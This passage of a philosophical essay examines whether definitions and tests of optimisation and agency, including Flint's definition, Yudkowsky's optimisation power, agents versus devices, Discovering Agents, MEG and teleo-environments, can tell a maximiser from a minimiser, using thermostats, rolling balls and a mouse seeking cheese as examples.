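In some of these machines, the result has to be interpreted because each point ends up at an angle on a circle instead of at +1 or −1. Somebody has to draw a line through the centre and treat the points on each side as a group. If two connected points are at right angles, half of the possible lines separate them and half don't, so the cut can depend on the line. Erementchouk and colleagues prove that their machine settles into a state where every line gives the same cut. Which group we call "+1" is still arbitrary, but it doesn't affect the cut.

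A device that settles has not necessarily found the lowest energy. Erementchouk and colleagues describe a basic machine that stops under the same condition as a search that moves one point at a time between two groups, as long as each move increases the cut (the number of edges joining the groups). On a square with two neighbouring corners in each group, every corner has one edge in the cut and one outside it, so moving any single corner leaves the cut unchanged. The search stops there, at a cut of 2 and an energy of 0, although grouping opposite corners together would give a cut of 4 and an energy of −4.

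Better designs do not fully remove this problem. Erementchouk, Shukla and Mazumder explain that no fast solver can guarantee more than 16/17 of the maximum cut on large graphs unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Cummins et al. (2025) compared several models of such devices with quantum annealing and found that the models had difficulty as the energy landscape changed during a run.

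If a device often stops at a cut of 2, Flint's definition seems to include those states in the device's target, just as a rolling ball's target includes every dip in a bumpy valley. We then can't say the device was trying to reach 4 and failed. This is close to the degenerate decomposition in which an agent wants to do exactly what it does.

The definition does avoid the even emptier claim that a system was optimising for whatever happens to it. It requires many starting points to lead to the same small set, so a single history isn't enough. *Defining optimization*, an agent foundations research group's page on the problem, lists the emptier claim as a difficult case but doesn't treat it as a serious challenge.

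### Balls, bottle caps and one-step solutions

Flint's definition applies to many things that are not agents. A ball rolls to the bottom of a valley from anywhere on its sides, so it counts as an optimising system, but a weak one because a barrier would stop it. A robot that lifted the ball over barriers would make the system more robust. *Defining optimization* also accepts that attractors are optimisers, and treats agents as a more interesting class of them.

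In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, Filan criticises the idea that a system optimises any quantity that would be much lower without it. A cap keeps water in a bottle, and Filan would have much less money without his liver, but the cap isn't optimising the amount of water and the liver isn't optimising his bank balance.

Flint doesn't count the bottle cap as an optimiser because the water starts in the bottle and stays there. A water molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back. Flint thinks we should not ask about the liver separately, but only about the whole system, which is a person earning money in an economy. Asking which part does the optimising is like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. The thermostat example supports this, since only the complete loop has positive or negative feedback.

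Filan argues in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* that the test he criticises can also miss real optimisers. For example, a house could have a second thermostat that takes over if the first fails. Removing the first would then make no difference to the temperature, even though the first controls it. The loop's sign gives the right answer here because we can measure it while the first thermostat is working.

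Filan wants a definition that we can check by reading a program, without running it. He regards agency as a mechanical fact about how a system works. But a thermostat's program contains k and not b, so we can't tell from reading it whether the room will approach 20 degrees. We would also have to inspect the wiring and the machine.

Some optimisers calculate their answer directly instead of gradually improving an estimate. To minimise x² − 6x + 10, a program can set the slope, 2x − 6, to zero and calculate that x is 6/2, or 3. If somebody overwrites the 6 before the division, nothing corrects the mistake. The lever machine is similar if it compares the voltages once and then pulls.

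Rosenblueth and colleagues discuss a snake that strikes at a frog too quickly to adjust its movement. They class the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, although they also say that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. They explain that signals from the goal must arrive at some time, but not necessarily during the movement.

The one-step program could fit Flint's definition because its output cell ends up holding 3 whatever it held before, but so could a program that always writes 3. Unlike that program, the one-step program gives the correct answer when the problem changes. Given x² − 8x + 20, for example, it returns 4. This is a difference in input-output behaviour, and the same answers also maximise the negatives of these functions.

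### Which states, and which direction of time

A fridge keeps its inside at 4 degrees and warms the kitchen. Someone who recorded only the kitchen's temperature might mistake it for a heater, but perturbing the system helps to correct this. If we put warm soup inside, the fridge works harder until the inside is back at 4 degrees. If we open the kitchen window on a cold day, the fridge works less and doesn't replace the heat the kitchen has lost.

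The choice of states can also make a system look more powerful than it is. Suppose a manufacturer adds ten switches to a thermostat, each of which springs back to "off". The thermostat now has 1,024 times as many starting states but the same number of target states, so it seems to achieve much more, even though its direction hasn't changed.

Whether a system counts as optimising also depends on how long we watch it. Flint says that a satellite in orbit is not an optimising system, because if we nudge it, it stays in its new orbit. But over a long enough period, drag from the thin upper atmosphere can bring a satellite down to Earth from many different low orbits. Similarly, a thermostat that runs out of power will let the room drift to the temperature outside. Flint suggests either assuming an external power source or specifying a time limit.

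Reversing time reverses the direction of a feedback loop. If we replace t with −t, the equation de/dt = −kbe becomes de/dt = kbe, so a film of a working thermostat played backwards looks like a film of one with its gain reversed. A film of a ball settling in a valley, played backwards, would show the ball climbing the side. We don't see this happen because friction turns the ball's motion into heat, and the heat almost never turns back into motion of the ball. Without friction, the ball would roll back and forth forever, and the film would look normal in either direction.

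In a thermostat, the present error causes the present heating, so the future state doesn't have to cause it. Rosenblueth and colleagues think purpose fell into disrepute mainly because people defined it to imply causes that come after their effects.

In classical mechanics, two different complete states of an isolated system never evolve into the same state. If one room starts at 12 degrees and another at 15, and both reach 20, the difference between them remains in their surroundings, such as in the air outside or the amount of fuel left at a power station. The target set is smaller than the basin only if we leave the surroundings out of the description.

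If the ignored variables were included, an elaborate enough code could match a system that approaches a target with one that avoids it, just as it could if the simulated agent had a clock and a record of its starting position. Flint's definition therefore needs a decision about which variables to ignore, but not a rule for what each state stands for. This decision is easy for a thermostat, because people care about the temperature of the room and not about the exact motion of every molecule outside.

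### Retargeting

We might exclude rolling balls by requiring optimising systems to be retargetable, a condition that Flint discusses but doesn't include in the definition. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change would give it a different target while leaving it an optimising system. For example, changing a few memory cells could make a robot move a vase to a different place, and flipping the sign of some critical computations could make the robot in the valley put the ball at the highest point instead of the lowest. No such change would make a ball roll to a different place by itself. A tree is an intermediate case, because we would have to alter the DNA in all of its cells to change the shape of its leaves.

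This condition fits the ordinary idea that a system with a goal could have had a different one. It is less clear where to draw the line. Turning a thermostat's dial is a bigger physical change than flipping a bit in a robot's memory, but much smaller than reshaping a valley. If the ball were iron and rolled on a table with magnets underneath, we could retarget it by moving the magnets.

Retargetability can show where a single sign flip is possible, but not which setting should count as "maximise", because flipping the signs in the robot's program together would still leave the ball at the bottom of the valley.

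Retargeting also can't separate a system's goal from its beliefs. If the thermostat is set to 20 degrees and somebody makes its thermometer read 3 degrees too low, the room will settle at 23 degrees. On Flint's definition, the system has a new target. We could also say that the thermostat is still aiming for 20 degrees and is wrong about the temperature. We can't choose between these descriptions by watching the room's temperature, because it would have changed in the same way if somebody had turned the dial to 23.

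The critical review of Flint's essay argues that the missing ingredient in agency is learning. An agent can steer many possible worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which world it is in. A thermostat could do this in a small way by running for a minute after installation, checking whether the size of the error has grown, and reversing its gain if so. It would then bring a room to 20 degrees whether or not the installer had crossed the leads.

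Unlike an ordinary thermostat, this one would keep its direction if someone moved it to another house, because its direction would depend on the rule "reverse the gain if the error has grown". If an engineer changed "grown" to "shrunk", the thermostat would learn to drive the temperature away from 20 degrees in every house.

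## How tests for agency choose a sign

Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests for which systems are agents, and many of these tests also measure how well a system's behaviour fits a particular goal. They usually express the goal as a utility function, U, which gives each outcome a number. We can check how a test treats the direction of optimisation by replacing U with −U and leaving the system unchanged. If the result changes, some part of the test distinguishes maximisers from minimisers, and we can look for it.

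### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described two ways to predict what an object will do. We can take the physical stance, using the laws of physics and what we know about the object's construction. Or we can take the intentional stance, treating the object as a rational agent and working out what it would do given its beliefs and desires.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the stances on examples based on Dennett's. Supposing that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a curve, so physics does better. For a neural network that plays Go, "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of the network's weights. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple.

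The intentional stance does choose a sign for the lever machine. A rational agent would pull the left lever, as the machine does, if it wanted high voltage, and the right lever if it wanted low voltage. But the sign comes from the assumption that the agent is rational. A perverse stance, which treats every object as an agent that picks whatever it wants least, would imply that the machine wants low voltage and would predict its behaviour just as well.

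*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises Dennett's view as the claim that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us to predict it. That is a reason to treat the Go program as an agent, but not to prefer the intentional stance to the perverse one. Dennett could reply that part of what we mean by a desire is that it tends to produce actions that satisfy it. The definition of desire would then fix the sign, as the causal definition of reward did.

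### Optimisation power in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky measures a result by how unlikely a random selection would be to do at least as well. If all outcomes are equally likely, the score for reaching outcome x is

−log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as x ÷ number of outcomes).

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of reaching the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least this good, so the score is −log₂(2/8), or 2 bits. Each further bit halves the probability of doing at least as well by chance, so a one-in-a-million result scores 19.9 bits.

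Reversing the preferences changes the score:

| Outcome reached | Bits under U | Bits under −U |
|---|---|---|
| best of 1,024 | 10 | 0 |
| second-best of 8 | 2 | 0.19 |
| fourth-best of 8 | 1 | 0.68 |
| worst of 1,024 | 0 | 10 |

An observer who didn't know a system's goal could calculate both scores and keep the higher one. This would choose a sign, but only by assuming that the system came close to achieving its goal.

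The observer would also have to limit which preferences she considers. If she could use any ordering of the outcomes, she could put whatever happened at the top, and every system would get the maximum score. One remedy is to subtract the length of the ordering's description from the score. Singling out one outcome from 1,024 takes about 10 bits, so an ordering made up to fit the result would gain nothing. U and −U have descriptions of nearly the same length, so the 10-bit difference in performance would normally decide between them. Description length alone couldn't settle the sign in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, and the observer can settle it here only because she also gives credit for success.

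Yudkowsky's measure gives little information about failure. A system that reaches the worst of 1,024 outcomes scores 0 bits, although this is as unlikely to happen by chance as reaching the best. A low score isn't evidence of optimisation, because scores are never negative and even a system that picks one of eight outcomes at random averages 1.09 bits.

*Optimization*, a wiki page that Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, still uses this measure, and describes optimisation as a viewpoint that we take when it makes outcomes easier to predict. When Magnus Carlsen plays chess, his victory is much easier to predict than his next move. Supposing that a ball on a rugged mountain is looking for the fastest route to the bottom is less useful, because the ball will roll into the first deep pit and stay there. This is a good reason to call Carlsen more of an optimiser than the ball. But we would also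 predict that Carlsen will win if we thought that he wanted to lose and was the world's worst player at losing.

*Order-theoretic optimization*, from the same research group as *Defining optimization*, defines optimisation without preferences. A system optimises if its states move up a given ordering over time. A ball rolling down a hill moves up an ordering that ranks low positions above high ones, and down the reverse ordering, so somebody has to choose the ordering's direction. The definition also doesn't determine which of two balls is optimising more strongly unless we add something like a probability for each state.

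### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg turn Dennett's two stances into rival statistical hypotheses. A "device" follows a rule that links what it has just seen and done to its next action. An "agent" has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it. Starting from even odds, the probability that a system is an agent is

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the probability of the observed actions averaged over many possible agents, and M_d is the same for devices.

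Real agents make mistakes, so each agent has an error rate, ε. It takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the remaining actions at random. The researchers average over every error rate from 0 to 1, with equal weight. Suppose that each of T choices has one best action and n others, and that the system took the best action h times. The probability of its behaviour, given the goal, is then

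(1/n)^(T − h) × 1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, h),

where C(T, h) is the number of ways to choose h items from T.

If the lever machine pulls the lever with the higher voltage ten times in a row, the formula gives 1/11 whether the machine's goal is high voltage (h = 10) or low voltage (h = 0). The results match because averaging up to an error rate of 1 includes agents that never take the best action, and with only two options such an agent is exactly an anti-rational planner. The formula therefore drops Dennett's assumption of rationality and can't determine the sign without it.

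With more than two options, the symmetry disappears. The experiments used a triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid containing a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. A device's rule could depend on its last move and on what was in the square in front, which allows about 10¹⁴ rules. The table shows minus the natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

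| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| heads for one balloon, then another (one goal only) | 64.49 | 92.14 |
| the same path, if agents can change goals | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

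For the direct walk to the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 means odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The wandering walk to the blue balloon gives even higher odds, because the path is longer and would be hard for a device to produce.

None of the four goals is to avoid anything, so the test can give different results for a walk and its mirror image. Suppose the triangle is in a long corridor with all the balloons beyond the east end. If it walks east for 20 steps, the formulas in *Agents and Devices* give odds of about 84 to 1 that it is an agent. If it walks west for 20 steps, the odds are about 41 million to 1 that it is a device. The results differ because only the walk east serves one of the four goals. An agent that wants a balloon but always makes a wrong move is a poor explanation of the walk west, because there are three wrong moves at every step and the triangle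 always makes the same one.

Negating the goals would not help. A penalty for touching a balloon makes every path that avoids the balloons equally good, so it doesn't predict a walk in either direction. We would have to add a fifth goal of reaching the west end, which would make the odds for the walk west about 17 to 1 in favour of an agent. So in this test, whoever writes the list of goals largely chooses the sign.

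### Would the system adapt?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that Orseau's approach considers only what a system actually does. If a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, its behaviour fits the goal of stopping the water, but the rock would not be bigger if the pipe were wider. The paper proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

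"Discovering Agents" gives the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can set off left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it sets off to the right, and 0.3 if it sets off to the left. The experimenter then changes how slippery the ice is or where the cheese usually is, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change.

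| Reaches chosen side | Cheese on right | Chance if right, left | Mouse that wants cheese | Mouse that avoids cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7, 0.3 | right | left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3, 0.7 | left | right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3, 0.7 | left | right |

Both mice adapt to both changes, so both pass.

The algorithm also identifies what an agent cares about. A variable counts as part of the agent's utility if the agent responds to changes in how that variable works, even after the experimenter cuts off all of the variable's effects. The response must also stop if the agent's decision no longer affects anything. By this standard, the mouse cares about the cheese for its own sake and about its position only as a means. It stops adapting to the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese.

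The algorithm checks whether the decision changes, not which way it changes. In the proof that the algorithm works, the experimenter inverts the function that sets the utility variable by flipping one sign, and the algorithm detects the agent because its decision changes. A minimiser would start with the opposite decision and also change it, so the algorithm identifies the same decision and utility variable if we replace U with −U. The sign comes from a separate assumption, that every agent chooses what maximises its expected utility after every intervention, which excludes an agent that systematically fails at what it wants.

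An ordinary thermostat fails the test because it behaves as before if somebody changes the heater so that it cools the room. Kenton and colleagues say that the thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. The thermostat that checks its own wiring would pass without its designers, and so would the version that drives every room away from 20 degrees.

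### Scoring maximisers and minimisers alike

MacDermott and colleagues wanted a score that varies by degree instead of a yes-or-no answer. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is higher the better we can predict a system's decisions by supposing that it is pursuing U. They compare the system's policy with a family of noisy planners for U, which have the Boltzmann form that we met earlier and differ only in β. The score is

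MEG_U(π) = max over β of the average of Σ [log π_β(d) − log(1/n)],

where the sum runs over the system's decisions, d is the option it takes, n is the number of options, and π_β(d) is the probability that the noisy planner would take the same option. The second term subtracts what we would get by guessing at random, so the score is never negative.

In this paper's example, the mouse can smell which side the cheese is on, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. U is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best-fitting planner has a β of log 2, or 0.69, and also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average log probability of its predictions is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the score is 0.19.

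The researchers allow β to be negative, so a mouse that goes towards the cheese only 20% of the time fits a planner with a β of −0.69 and also scores 0.19. They prove that multiplying U by any number except zero, including −1, leaves every score unchanged, whereas Amin and Singh needed their scaling factor to be positive. The result also holds for a series of decisions, because a planner with a negative β expects to keep minimising U at every later step.

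MacDermott and colleagues say this fits the idea that the score measures how unlikely the system's performance on U is to be an accident. In a footnote, they suggest making the score negative whenever the system does worse on U than a random policy would.

| Goes towards cheese | Best β for U | Score for U or −U | Signed score for U | Signed score for −U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | ∞ | 0.69 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
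| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.69 | 0.19 | −0.19 | 0.19 |

The unsigned score can show that the mouse is steering by the cheese, but not whether it is looking for cheese or avoiding it. The signed score distinguishes a mouse that finds the cheese from one that avoids it. An observer who takes the goal with the highest signed score to be what the mouse wants is again assuming that the mouse is good at getting what it wants.

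The researchers tried the unsigned score on a four-by-ten grid where an agent has to walk past a cliff to a goal while the wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. The best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was one square, and 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 when it was two, three and four squares. Easier goals generally gave lower scores because more policies do well on them, so success is weaker evidence of trying. When the researchers searched for the best-fitting utility function instead, the scores stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal explained that behaviour. For policies that acted at random some of the time, the best-fitting utility function gave a score of 26.1 with 10% random actions and 0.09 with 90%. The researchers didn't test a policy designed to minimise its reward, so the experiments provide little evidence about negative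 values of β.

The score depends heavily on what the utility function can refer to. If it can refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, since we can always suppose that a system wants to do exactly what it does. The researchers avoid this by defining goals over the results of actions, and mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. They add that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes wouldn't be very informative.

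### Goals and beliefs together

All these tests take the system's surroundings as known. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) also leaves open what the system believes about its surroundings. It describes the system's goal and beliefs with a single object, a teleo-environment, which responds to the system's actions with new observations and marks each step as a success or not. The system cannot see these marks. If its policy gives the highest possible chance of at least one success, we may treat it as having the goal and beliefs that the teleo-environment represents, even if those beliefs are false.

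Replacing U with −U makes the optimal policy the one with the lowest chance of success, so a policy that is optimal under U usually isn't under −U. The definition therefore has a direction, but it doesn't determine whether a mouse is seeking cheese or avoiding it. Suppose a mouse always runs away from the smell of cheese. This policy is optimal in a teleo-environment where success means avoiding cheese and the smell comes from the side where the cheese is. It is equally optimal in one where success means getting cheese and the smell comes from the side opposite the cheese. Alice's call in the poker game was ambiguous in the same way, because reversing both what she wanted and what she expected left her action unchanged.

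McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one interpretation of this kind, although it may be trivial. For example, if nothing a system does can affect its chance of success, every policy is optimal. They also prove that a policy is the only optimal one for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic. For any deterministic policy, we can invent an environment in which a single departure from it makes success impossible. A system that deliberately minimises something is therefore also a maximiser of something else. The researchers describe this as a kind of "no-go theorem", because it means that we cannot identify agents by checking whether their behaviour is optimal for some goal.

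One of their examples shows how easily an observer could get the sign wrong. An agent has two steps in which to succeed at least once. On the first step, it succeeds with probability 0.9 and enters situation X, and otherwise it fails and enters situation Y. On the second step, action A succeeds only in X and action B succeeds only in Y, but the agent can't tell which situation it is in. Taking A leaves its chance of succeeding at least once at 0.9, because A works only if the agent has already succeeded. Taking B raises that chance to 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, so it should take B. Someone who saw only the second step would see it choose an action that succeeds 10% of the time over one that succeeds 90% of the time, and might well conclude that it was trying to fail.

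Under the framework, a limited agent can count as optimal if it does as well as any system with the same limits, such as having no memory. The researchers don't yet have a way to identify the most natural of a system's many interpretations, but they suspect that the answer involves these limits.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, also look inside the system. They start with a decision problem that includes a goal and some facts the system can't observe, and check whether the system's internal states can be interpreted as beliefs about those facts and whether it acts optimally given these beliefs and the goal. This rules out interpretations whose beliefs don't match how the internal states change. But the test again requires optimal action, so a system that always did the opposite of what was best for the goal would fail under that goal and could pass under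 the reverse.

### A mouse that always gets it wrong

Suppose a mouse really does want cheese but has a reversed sense of smell, so that it always goes to the side without any. The tests give the following results, depending on which goal we propose:

| Test | Wants cheese | Wants to avoid cheese |
|---|---|---|
| optimisation power | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| agent or device | fits equally well | fits equally well |
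| adaptation | passes | passes |
| goal-directedness, unsigned | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| goal-directedness, signed | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| teleo-environments | optimal if it locates the smell wrongly | optimal if it locates the smell correctly |

None of the tests derives the right sign from the mouse's behaviour. Optimisation power and the signed score favour the wrong one, because under both, getting an outcome counts as evidence of wanting it. A helper who relied on them would hide the cheese. The tests that give equal results for both signs wouldn't mislead her, but they wouldn't help her decide what to do with the cheese either.

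Teleo-environments are the most useful here because they show that the helper needs to find out where the mouse thinks the smell is coming from. She could block its nose and let it look for the cheese by sight. If it then runs straight to the cheese, a faulty sense of smell is a better explanation than a dislike of cheese, assuming the mouse's eyes aren't reversed as well.

### Agency relative to a frame

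In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that any measurement of a system's agency depends on choices the person measuring has to make, which they call a reference frame. They start from four conditions philosophers have proposed for agency: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that each condition depends on the frame.

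The boundary between an agent and its surroundings is often unclear. If a person feels her way with a stick, the stick could count as part of either. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own test, the source of an action depends on which causes the model includes. In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, two essentially equivalent causal models describe the same mouse, but Kenton's algorithm finds an agent only in the one that has separate variables for mechanisms.

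A test for agency needs a rule for excluding silly goals, since otherwise we could say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Whether a system counts as adaptive also depends on the definition we choose. A system that follows a fixed rule giving different actions in different situations is adaptive if any change of action counts, but not if the system has to change the rule itself.

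Abel and colleagues say that their argument is philosophical and that they haven't formally proved their claim. Their conclusion is also more general than their premises. They claim that two reasonable frames disagree about adaptation in many systems, and about the source of action in some. This leaves open whether some systems count as agents in every reasonable frame. In relativity, observers can disagree about which of two distant events happened first, but they all agree that a cause came before its effect. Similarly, a person crossing a road might count as an agent in every reasonable frame.

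They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong, because they suggest that we might choose frames by how well the frames predict or explain. Still, the choice can matter a lot. For the walk west along the corridor, adding one goal to the list changed the verdict from almost certainly a device to probably an agent.

A choice of boundary can also reverse a system's apparent goal. Suppose an installer crosses a thermostat's leads, so that the machine it controls cools a cold room. If we draw the boundary around the thermostat alone, its apparent goal is to bring the room to 20 degrees, and the equipment it relies on is faulty. If we include the leads and the machine, the system drives the room away from 20 degrees. Both descriptions are correct, but they are useful for different practical questions. The thermostat should keep a room comfortable if it is moved alone to a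 properly wired house, but not if the rest of the equipment is moved with it.

A frame could also include a rule about whether agents tend to get what they want. Abel and colleagues don't list one, but the tests that favour one sign in the mouse's case depend on it. Prediction can't help us choose this rule, as it can with boundaries or lists of goals, because a perverse agent with the opposite goal would do all the same things.
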